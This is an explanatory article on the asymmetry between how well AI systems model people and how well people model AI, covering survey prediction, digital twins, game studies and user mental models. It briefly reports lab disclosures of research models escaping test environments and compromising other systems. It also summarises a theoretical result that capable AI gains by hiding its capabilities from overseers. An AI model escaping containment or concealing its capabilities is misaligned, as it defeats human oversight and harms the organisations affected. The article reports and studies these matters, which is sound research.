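# The asymmetry between AI systems' models of humans and humans' models of AI

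## What is the asymmetry, and why does it worry people?

An AI system's replies depend on what it has learned about the person using it, and that person decides what to ask and what to believe based on some idea of how the system behaves. A *modelling asymmetry* is a difference between how well an AI system models people and how well those people model the system. Either side could have the better model, but people worry about the case in which the AI does. Most of the discussion concerns large language models (LLMs), which developers train first to predict text and then to act as assistants or agents.

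In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, "A narrowing window to understand AI", Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warn that human understanding of AI is declining while AI's understanding of humans deepens. They blame AI systems that design other AI systems, AI systems that communicate among themselves, and agents that stay with a user for a long time and learn as they go. They argue that such an agent can build a detailed model of someone's behaviour and preferences over many interactions. They say the model might also capture "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging", as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*.

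Horvitz and West want people to keep enough insight into AI systems for meaningful oversight, but they do not ask people to grasp every parameter. They think people with even a partial understanding can catch risks before they become too embedded to undo. A Chinese newspaper report, *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026), gives more of their reasoning. They warn that AI outputs may come to fit people's expectations more than they reflect reality, and they argue that people need to watch how AI systems reshape human goals and judgement, as well as what the systems do. Their subtler fear is that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

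This is an argument rather than a measurement, and some parts of it could be true without the others. People's understanding of AI might be falling, or it might be rising more slowly than AI's understanding of people; the gap would widen either way. 刘 reports the editorial as claiming that AI *already* understands people better than they understand it. That comparison needs a common scale, and there isn't an obvious one. For example, it's unclear how many facts about a neural network should count as much as knowing that a customer is lonely. A fair comparison would give both sides the same kind of task, such as guessing the other's next answer.

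### What each side knows about the other

*Theory of mind*, or mentalising, is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in work on chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists later built their standard test around false beliefs. In the version that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses, a boy called Maxi believes his chocolate is in the blue cupboard, but someone moved it to the green one while he was away. To say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, a child has to separate Maxi's belief from what the child knows to be true. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) draws on the psychological literature to add that a valid test must also rule out simpler routes to the right answer, such as keyword matching.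 This is hard with LLMs because their training data may include many similar stories.

A *user model* is whatever an AI system represents or infers about the person it is dealing with, whether or not it is accurate. The definition in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also includes mistaken beliefs about the user. The researchers gave real conversations to three small open models and then asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as education, continent and trust in AI. They treated the probabilities the model assigned to the answers as its "belief". They compressed the information behind these beliefs into 128 numbers, which they could edit and write back into the model. In one of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, the edits changed the answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, against 13%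 for random edits of the same size. However, attributes the researchers had not targeted also changed 37% of the time on average. The edits altered the models' behaviour as well as their answers about the user. Lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low shifted travel advice towards cheaper options, and changing the user's inferred intent changed whether a model refused the same harmful request.

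People, in turn, have a *mental model of an AI*, a working idea of what the system can do, what it will do and why. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) emphasizes the system's limits, meaning its strengths, its weaknesses and where its errors begin. A wrong idea of those limits can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in a .gitignore, a file that tells version-control software what to leave out. If the agent can read them, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

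People make more intimate mistakes about AI companions. A companion's replies change as context accumulates, and *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) reports that users commonly take this change as evidence that the companion has come to understand and care about them.

### Predicting, inferring and explaining

"Understanding" someone can mean predicting what they will do, inferring what they think or feel, or explaining why they act as they do. Everyday speech doesn't distinguish these abilities because people tend to have all three together, but a machine can have one without the others.

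In another version of the false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and then someone moves it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a solver can predict where Sally will look from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to her. Explaining why she looks there requires a causal model in which beliefs produce actions, so that one can work out what would happen if her belief were different. Changing Sally's mind on purpose, rather than by luck, requires something like that model too.

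A model can also infer what people think without being able to predict what they will do. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 correctly answered about 90% of questions about characters' mental states, but only about 50% of questions about what the characters would do next and 15% of questions asking it to judge the behaviour. GPT-4 is now an old model, but *DialToM* (2026) cites a later benchmark, RecToM, that found a similar gap in leading models, which keep track of mental states but then fail to act on them.

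Yin and colleagues argue that what researchers call theory of mind in AI is sophisticated behavioural prediction from statistical patterns, with no grasp of the minds behind the behaviour. They would prefer to study how people and AI systems adapt to each other, as in *mutual theory of mind*, where each side forms a model of the other and revises it from feedback. They may be right about how these systems work, but it is less clear that this should reassure anyone. A system that can predict which sentence will get a hesitant customer to pay has an advantage over that customer, whether or not it understands what hesitation is.

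The same distinctions apply to people looking at AI. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year may predict its behavior well without knowing how it works, while an engineer who can explain its training may be unable to predict its next answer. Knowing how a system works also does not necessarily make someone better at supervising it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant into which the researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes. Some participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and others watched one that also explained how it works. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions and handed in letters with more grammatical errors. The researchers suspect that these participants trusted the assistant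 too much. The study was small and tested only one kind of error, and its eight-person pilot had pointed in the opposite direction, so the finding is best treated as a caution against assuming that explaining a system helps people control it.

### Where the gap can lie

The obvious way to measure the asymmetry is by how often each side's guesses about the other are right. An AI system's model of a user can be long and confident but still inaccurate. On the human side, *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) summarises research showing that users know AI systems behave unlike human colleagues but struggle to predict when a system will fail, and that explanations do not reliably help.

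Depth of mentalising is a separate measure, which counts the nested steps in reasoning such as "she thinks that I think". An AI sales agent might register that a customer wants a cheap phone. It might also register that the customer expects to be pushed towards the expensive one, and recommend a mid-priced phone first to earn some trust. A customer who has never considered that the agent has a model of them is reasoning at a shallower level, however much they know about phones.

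Louis Rosenberg, a researcher at the company Unanimous AI, also describes a difference in memory, which he calls continuity asymmetry. A platform can record which persuasive tactics work on a given person, while the person meets what look like different characters and learns nothing lasting about any of them. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, lists six more respects in which the sides may differ: familiarity, emotion, information, strategy, intelligence and authority. Emotion is the most striking of these, because a system with a camera may read a user's face, but an avatar's face is fabricated, so reading it tells the user nothing about the system. Rosenberg advocates regulation and writes mostly about what unregulated products could do, and some of his claims are too strong, such as the claim that a user must know *nothing* about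 the system. Users can read about it and test it.

The asymmetry's scale is the feature with the least precedent in human relationships. One system can model millions of people and compare them, whereas each user sees only their own conversations. But scale also helps people understand AI. Millions of users share the same underlying model, so one researcher's discovery about it can help all of them. Studying a single person can't reveal that much about everyone else.

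### Who is on the AI side

An AI system's model of its user may sit in several places. Holmov and colleagues found a user model in the LLM's internal activity during a conversation. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, look instead at the software around the LLM, which may keep profiles, summaries or numerical descriptions of a user from one session to the next. They distinguish the user model from plain memory. A stored note that someone is vegetarian becomes part of the user model only when the system uses it in a decision, such as which restaurant to suggest.

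The asymmetry also involves the company that runs the system, which may hold the stored data and decides what the system is for. The company also knows things about its AI that nobody else can check. The security researcher Thorsten Holz makes this point in *Who checks what AI can do?*, discussing recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the labs for reporting the incidents but notes that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them.

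A user's ignorance about an AI system can have two causes. The developer knows some facts and withholds them from everyone else, which disclosure would fix. Even the developer doesn't know other facts, because nobody can yet explain why the model does what it does. Horvitz and West worry mainly about this second kind of ignorance, which no disclosure rule can cure. It can put the company at a disadvantage too, since the company may hold every record of its users and still be unable to say what its own model has inferred about them.

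### Older asymmetries

George Akerlof's market for "lemons" is a well-known economic account of one-sided knowledge. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only an average price and the owners of good cars withdraw. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems whose capabilities buyers cannot see. In such a market, the hidden facts concern the goods. A modelling asymmetry adds knowledge of the buyer, which the AI system itself may use to tailor what it tells them.

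Surveillance is a closer comparison. Frank Pasquale and Shoshana Zuboff have written about firms that watch customers who cannot watch back. Anyone who has used a recommendation feed has been in that position. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) describes users who can see the recommendations but not how the system produced them. Much of the present worry carries over from this, but conversational AI also observes and responds in the same exchange, so it can try something, see how the person reacts and adjust within a minute. Having data also doesn't guarantee a good model of a person. A firm might predict little from years of purchase records, while a chatbot with no records might infer a good deal from three paragraphs.

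A plain difference in capability is something else again. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether people and far more capable AI systems would go on benefiting from each other simply because each needs the other. In Mohseni's model the two sides divide one unit of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to keep their contribution coming, so it will concede at most the fraction of its output that depends on them. Write θ for the AI's independence, from 0 (it produces nothing without people) to 1 (it doesn't need them), and *x* for the share that people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. Exchange alone can then keep both sides better off only while

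θ < 1 − *x*,

provided that *x* is also enough to sustain the human labour and institutions the AI relies on. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. With the payoff function Mohseni uses for computations, people then need a quarter of the resources, and the arrangement can last only until the AI is three-quarters independent. Past that point people keep their old standard of living only if they can impose large costs on the AI or if it cares about them, and if its goals are insatiable, the care required approaches perfect alignment as capability grows. Mohseni assumes, and does not prove, that human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable.

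That model doesn't measure how well the AI predicts people. An AI could outbid people for land and energy while predicting them badly, and a modest system with good records could predict a person well but have no other power over them. The two problems overlap in Mohseni's result on concealment, where people's ability to read the AI matters. If people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised it as such, then under certain conditions every highly capable AI, including an aligned one, does better by hiding what it can do.

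### When the gap does no harm

Being understood by something you don't understand isn't harmful in itself, and users often want it because a helper who understands them can help them better. Personalisation, which means adapting what an AI says or does to information about the particular user, saves people from explaining themselves each time and can also correct their mistakes. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) recounts an interview study in which an AI showed participants its picture of their values. One participant realised that she had misread survey questions that the AI had interpreted correctly. Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, though their conviction is weak evidence that it does.

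The same researchers use "weaponized empathy" for the risk that memory, personalisation and awareness of a user's values, which make an AI feel helpful, also become means of persuasion. Even Rosenberg accepts that copying a person's speech rhythm and gestures to build rapport could benefit a tutor's pupils as well as a salesman's employer. Whether the gap does harm therefore depends heavily on the AI side's aims, which are among the things that a user with a poor model of the system is least able to check.

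## How well do AI systems predict and read people?

AI systems are fairly good at predicting how groups of people will respond to a message or a question, but much worse at predicting what a particular person will say. The best of them can also beat people at simple games that reward guessing an opponent's next move. But they make some odd mistakes about people, a few of which come from storing and recalling too much information. Most published numbers come from models that newer ones have replaced, which matters more for some findings than for others.

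### Groups

In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different one or none, and researchers compare the groups' answers to a question. The team gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary respondent, the message and the question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many imaginary respondents in each condition and used the difference between the conditions' average answers as the model's prediction of the message's effect.

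GPT-4's predictions of experimental results correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, put the correlation at 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4 might have read the results during training, but the correlation stayed high when the researchers looked only at experiments that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes another result that memory can't explain, in which GPT-4 forecast a group's answers months before the group gave them.

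GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. This is a demanding comparison because averaging many guesses cancels out much of the individual error, so a pool usually does better than a single forecaster. In 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once, GPT-4's correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. So the human forecasts contained some information about people that GPT-4's lacked.

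GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. The correlation doesn't reflect this error, since it would be a perfect 1 even if every prediction were exactly double the true effect. Someone choosing between two messages, even harmful ones, could rely on GPT-4's ranking, but someone deciding whether a campaign was worth its cost would be badly misled.

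Predicting how much a message will shift opinion is also a different task from predicting what the opinion is. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested the second ability. They asked 45 models how people's answers would be spread across the options in 20 datasets, which ranged from political surveys to moral dilemmas. They measured each error by total variation distance (TVD), the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to turn the predicted spread into the real one. The score is

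S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the real spread of answers, Q is the model's prediction and U is an even spread over all the options. (In practice they averaged the denominator over each dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that knows nothing and spreads its bets evenly scores 0.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On a yes-or-no question that people split 70 to 30, that score is roughly equivalent to predicting 58 to 42. Ten of the models scored below zero, which means they did worse than predicting an even spread of answers. The models did best on stated opinions and worse on choices, such as which gamble to take or whom to save in a moral dilemma. Even the best models often scored below zero on questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and which jokes are funny. Hu and colleagues connect this to safety training, which may make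 it harder for a model to reproduce views it has learned to avoid.

Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improves predictions on questions where most people agree but worsens them where people are divided. This makes sense, since developers train an assistant to give one good answer even when the public would give several. Scores fell further when the models were asked for a specific group's answers, by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice but only 1.2 for men or women, although the questions had been picked because groups differ on them.

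Newer models have replaced all the leading SimBench models. Larger models and those with more general knowledge scored higher, so current models would probably do better. But more time to reason didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering. Hu and colleagues suspect that models that deliberate carefully are poor at imitating people who answer from gut feeling. Longer reasoning may therefore do little to help newer models predict people's answers.

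Training a model on human answers improves its predictions of people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and used it to further train Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. In studies the new model had not seen, its predictions were 36% closer to the real spread of answers than the original model's, and it beat GPT-4o by 15%. When it had seen some conditions of an experiment and had to predict the others, the gain was 71%. Anyone with a large set of records of how people responded in similar situations could presumably do the same.

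A newer system, described in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a system that always predicts no difference. The test surveys came from the same families as the system's training data, so this was an easier test than predicting responses on an unfamiliar topic.

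Polling is a harder test for AI systems. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report by Smith and colleagues (2026), tested surveys in which "digital twins", AI stand-ins for particular people, replaced the respondents. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), by the same team, adds that the twins exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. This resembles GPT-4's error with effect sizes, where the model also picked up a real pattern but exaggerated it.

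Elections can test a model's predictions against results it cannot have memorised. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, across 14 US Senate races, synthetic survey data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error), compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells conventional surveys, so it has an interest in this result. Even so, the synthetic data was not hopelessly inaccurate, given that it came from a model instead of voters.

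### Individuals

Someone's age, education and politics are enough to guess many of their survey answers, so a test of individual prediction has to show what a model gains from knowing about that particular person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with more than 1,000 US adults for two hours each. They gave each transcript to an LLM and had it respond to surveys and behavioural experiments as that person would. The participants completed the same tasks themselves, then repeated them two weeks later.

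The researchers needed the second round because people don't repeat themselves exactly. A person who is "fairly" worried about crime today may be "very" worried in a fortnight, with no real change of mind. A simulation can't be blamed for failing to match answers that their owner wouldn't match either. Researchers therefore divide the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation matches / share of answers the person repeats.

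Park's simulations scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The score is the share of a person's answers that the simulation matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. If someone repeats 80 answers out of 100 and the simulation matches 68, the score is 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that the simulations gave the right answer 85% of the time.

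A simulation can predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do, although researchers often treat human consistency as a ceiling. Suppose that a person answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.8 each time and "no" otherwise. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A simulation that always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time, and dividing by 0.68 gives a normalised accuracy of 118%. A simulation that varied its answers as much as the person does would score only 100%. People may also remember and repeat what they said two weeks earlier, which raises their consistency and so lowers the simulation's normalised score. A score near 100% would mean that a simulation predicts someone about as well as their own earlier answers do, and those answers are a limited guide to a person.

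A more informative comparison is with simulations given only demographic facts, which reached about 70%. The two-hour interviews added roughly 15 points, which is a real gain, but most of the score was available without them. The participants may also be easier to simulate than most people, since they came from an opt-in online panel and were willing to sit through a long interview. The 85% comes from the first version of the work, which used a model that has since been superseded. A later version repeats the analyses with Claude Opus 5.5, which is current.

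Later tests of digital twins have had weaker results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers 19 preregistered studies and 164 outcomes. The twins' answers correlated with those of the people they copied at only 0.20 on average, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on another study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they copied.

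Simulations can score 85% on one measure and 0.20 on another partly because the two numbers measure different things. If 90 out of 100 people say that restaurants should be clean, a simulation that gives this answer for everybody matches 90% of them but doesn't help identify the ten who disagree. A correlation across people measures only how well the simulation tells them apart. The studies also used different questions and different information about each person, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap.

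The stricter measure, which tests whether a system can tell individuals apart, is usually more relevant to the asymmetry between an AI system and its user. A shop can know that most customers like discounts without a model of any particular customer, but to know which customer will pay full price, it has to tell them apart.

Other researchers have trained models on people's choices instead of describing people to them. Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur by further training a Llama model on Psych-101, a large collection of data from laboratory experiments, to predict participants' choices. Hu and colleagues then tested Centaur on SimBench, whose tasks are mostly quite unlike those experiments. Centaur scored 8.5, higher than the untuned Llama but only about half the 16.6 scored by Llama's ordinary assistant version. It did preserve the spread of answers on divisive questions, which assistant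 training tends to narrow. SimBench scores predictions about groups, so this result is weak evidence of how well Centaur predicts one participant's next choice. But it suggests that skill at predicting people's choices in a laboratory carries over only weakly to what else they think and do.

### Reading a person from what they say

Park's study also tested reading, since the 15 points that the interviews added measure how much an LLM can draw from a person's own words. But a two-hour interview about someone's life provides far more information than the few sentences a person types to a shopping assistant, and survey questions come with a short list of possible answers. Good survey predictions also don't establish that a model can do different kinds of tasks, such as working out a private fact like someone's income or recognising an anonymous author by their style.

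LLMs make such guesses in ordinary conversation, and the guesses shape their advice, as Holmov and colleagues' edits showed, so a confident misreading can affect a user as much as an accurate reading. The data scientist James Zou says in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* that a model that builds a picture of its user to personalise its replies may rely on stereotypes and reach the wrong conclusion about who the user is or what they need.

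Zou and Mirac Suzgun also tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief, and found that even leading models often failed to recognise that a person held a false belief. In Zou's example, a user tells ChatGPT they believe that people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering "10%".

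Zou concludes that the models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. That may be right, but developers also train assistants to correct misinformation, and this training could suppress the right answer even if the model had registered the user's belief. The test can't easily distinguish a failure to recognize the belief from a failure to state it. Either failure is bad in a doctor's assistant or a tutor, because helping someone correct a misconception starts with acknowledging that they have it.

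The models in that study included GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, so the error rates are out of date. But Zou was surprised that the newer models built for reasoning still had trouble. As with SimBench, more reasoning did not reliably produce better insight into people.

### Guessing an opponent's next move

A game is a harder test than a false-belief story because a player has to act on their guess about the other side, and loses points if the guess is bad. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of LLMs with 251 people in two such games. Both the LLMs and the people played against a computer program, though the people thought they were playing another person.

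In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The player earns points by anticipating the employer. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect, so players lost points if they followed any steady habit. On a scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.545 per round over 150 rounds and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

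Other models did considerably worse. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 and DeepSeek's chat model 0.359, both by shirking in nearly every round, which is about the easiest pattern for an employer to predict. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned even less.

Sohail and colleagues then had these three models predict the employer's choice before each move, and used the prediction to pick the best reply. All three earned much more, and GPT-4.1 rose to 0.556, level with the human players. The instruction may have brought out an existing ability to read opponents in GPT-4.1, since it predicted the employer better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, so much of their gain probably came from no longer making the same move every round. Players who switched more often generally earned more, so points in this game are an imperfect measure of how well a player reads its opponent.

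The second game was rock-paper-scissors, except that the LLMs saw meaningless letters instead of the moves' usual names. The opponents had three levels of sophistication, from a program that ignored the player's reasoning to one that reasoned two steps deep. GPT-5 scored above the human average at every level. As the opponent became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse, but GPT-5 did better. Sohail and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the players' choices to estimate how sophisticated each player thought the opponent was. By that estimate, GPT-5 adjusted correctly to all three levels, whereas people adjusted clearly only to the simplest.

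This is the best evidence here that an AI system can work out an opponent better than people can, but the conditions favoured the AI. People had three seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while GPT-5 had the full history of the game in its prompt and could reason before answering. More importantly, the opponent was an algorithm that followed its rule throughout, without the boredom or hunches that can change how a person plays. GPT-5 was better than a group of mostly young adults at working out such a rule, but that doesn't show it would be better at working out how one of those adults plays. The runs took place between August and October 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones involved, so the losing scores in particular shouldn't be read as a limit on what LLMs can do.

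### Predicting words too well

LLMs learn by predicting the next word, and people do something similar when they read, spending less time on predictable words than on surprising ones. For years, language models that predicted words better also better explained how long people spent on each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) shows that this relationship reversed in studies from about 2022 onwards. Among the newest models, those that predict text better are worse at explaining human reading times.

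Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between language models' predictions and human reading times to two kinds of memory. A child has met at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many, and retains much more of what it was trained on. Given "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", the model predicts "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. LLMs also keep a nearly perfect record of the text in front of them, so they can use a name from thousands of words earlier, when a person reading a long novel may have forgotten who it refers to. In line with this explanation, models fit human reading times better when researchers train them on less text or weaken their access to earlier words.

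The mismatch is largest where people get confused. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most readers first think the hiker came across a dog, then have to reconsider at "was". The U.S. National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes research in which such sentences added 584 milliseconds of rereading, while the largest prediction from any of the language models was 29 milliseconds. The models did well at predicting the pause when readers met an unexpected word and kept reading, but they missed most of the rereading.

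These studies predict a reader's surprise at a word from how unlikely the model rated that word. They don't test whether an LLM can say where a reader is likely to stumble, and it might well be able to. A good teacher can say which step of a proof will confuse the class even if it doesn't confuse her. So the finding is mainly evidence against using an LLM as a stand-in for a person, and weaker evidence against its ability to reason about one.

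People often use LLMs as stand-ins for other people, for instance to test instructions before real users see them. The foundation's example is an AI assistant helping someone put up a shelf. If a step doesn't make clear whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud, a simulated user may follow it without trouble, and the problem will go unnoticed until a real user drills a hole in the wrong place.

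## How well do people predict and read AI systems?

People guess an LLM's answers somewhat better than chance, and they tend to be overconfident in their guesses. They are not much better at telling which of its answers are right. Predicting what a system will do during a long task is even harder, and in 2026 one model's conduct surprised professional AI testers.

### Guessing the next answer

*Simulatability* is how accurately an observer can predict a system's output on a new input. To measure it, researchers show someone a question and the system's answer, then change the question and ask what the system will answer now. In one item from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the first question is whether you could use Dustin Hoffman's Oscars as bowling pins, and GPT-4 answers no. In the new question, someone has altered the Oscars to match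 the size, shape and weight of standard pins. An observer might guess that GPT-4 will now answer yes, since the obvious objection no longer applies. The guess is correct if GPT-4 does answer yes, whether or not that is the sensible answer.

Hong and Roth used 50 yes-or-no questions, each with seven changed versions, and recruited 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. LLMs wrote three of the versions freely. The other four each followed a fixed rule: reversing an assumption, swapping a key word for a related one, changing a word such as "all" to "some", or adding background facts.

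The volunteers guessed correctly 61.4% of the time. When they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, they guessed correctly 63.4% of the time, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The small gain in accuracy could easily be luck in a study of this size. The rise in confidence was large, but some of it may have come from practice, since the volunteers always saw the items first without the explanation.

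The bowling item shows why an explanation might not help much. GPT-4 explained that Oscars and pins differ in shape and weight, and that the game would probably damage the Oscars. The new question fixes the first problem but not the second, so a reader could use the explanation to support either guess.

The volunteers' accuracy depended heavily on how the question had changed. Without explanations, they were right 82% of the time when only a quantity word changed, but 36% of the time when the question reversed an assumption, which is worse than random guessing. Across Hong and Roth's full set of questions, reversing an assumption changed the model's answer about 53% of the time, so always predicting a change, or never predicting one, would have been right about half the time. The volunteers seem to have had definite but often mistaken ideas about which changes would alter GPT-4's answers.

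An observer can also simply assume that the model will repeat its first answer. Some volunteers gave this as the reason for their predictions, but the instructions had suggested it, so it's unclear how often people would do this unprompted. By the same rough comparison with the full set, this rule would have been right about 54% of the time, only a few percentage points less often than the volunteers were.

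Hong and Roth measured this habit directly only in LLM "judges", which made the same kind of predictions. Explanations generally made the judges less likely to repeat GPT-4's first answer. The drop was largest when that answer was wrong, at 20 to 30 percentage points on questions written by LLMs.

Explanations also appeared to raise the judges' accuracy far more than people's, by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger. But the judges, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and much of their gain came from guessing more often. On one set of questions, the weaker judge went from guessing 44% of the time to 77%, but its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 81% to 85%. The judges' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so LLM judges are poor substitutes for people in this kind of study.

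Tests like this can show only so much about how well people understand a very capable system. If a model is nearly always right about facts, a person has to know the right answer to predict the model's, and someone who needed to ask doesn't know it. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move but can safely predict that it will win. Users often need only the second kind of prediction, about whether the system will do a particular job well.

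### Choosing what to trust it with

People usually decide whether to give an LLM a task after seeing it do a different one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term *human generalisation function* for how a person estimates a model's chance of answering one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

In one survey, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw an LLM's answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Respondents didn't revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers searched for pairs that would lead to revisions. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks, from law to arithmetic.

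People generalised in fairly consistent ways. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict when a respondent's belief would change. Given one case where a belief changed and one where it didn't, BERT identified the case with the change about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that knew only whether the LLM's earlier answer was correct. GPT-4, which saw ten examples but had no special training, managed 64%. An AI system can therefore have a useful model of people's models of AI, and in this case training on the right data mattered more than general capability.

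LLMs, however, failed on questions that people expected them to get right. Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three people were playing in a soccer match, then got an almost identical problem wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but couldn't tell which of two simple stories described something clearly wrong. Respondents who had seen the model's correct answers gave it a higher chance of getting the next questions right, but it got them wrong.

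Because of such mistakes, a more capable model can do worse on the very cases that people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h(x | f) is the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. In real use, the mix depends on what people think the model can do.

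A more capable model can leave its users with more errors if they misjudge what it can do. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users of the second see it handle multivariable calculus and assume it can do single-variable calculus too. They give it equal numbers of questions from all three subjects, and it gets a third of them wrong.

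Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's beliefs about each model matched what it got right and wrong. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for users willing to rely on a model with a 50% chance of being right, but worst (0.379) for users who wanted a 99% chance.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the best score at the 99% setting was only 0.392. The score at that setting is roughly people's average doubt about questions the model gets wrong. So people would have given GPT-4 a better than 60% chance on questions it failed, and they would have been nearly as wrong about the other seven models. These beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. The result is good evidence that people misplace their trust in LLMs, but only slight evidence that they misplace it more in better ones.

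All eight models are long out of date. Later studies examine related mistakes but don't repeat the test on current models. In controlled simulations, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that early impressions of an AI carried over to unrelated tasks, as if it had one overall level of ability. This mistake is easy to make when one chat window offers grammar correction, travel planning and legal research.

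### Telling right answers from wrong ones

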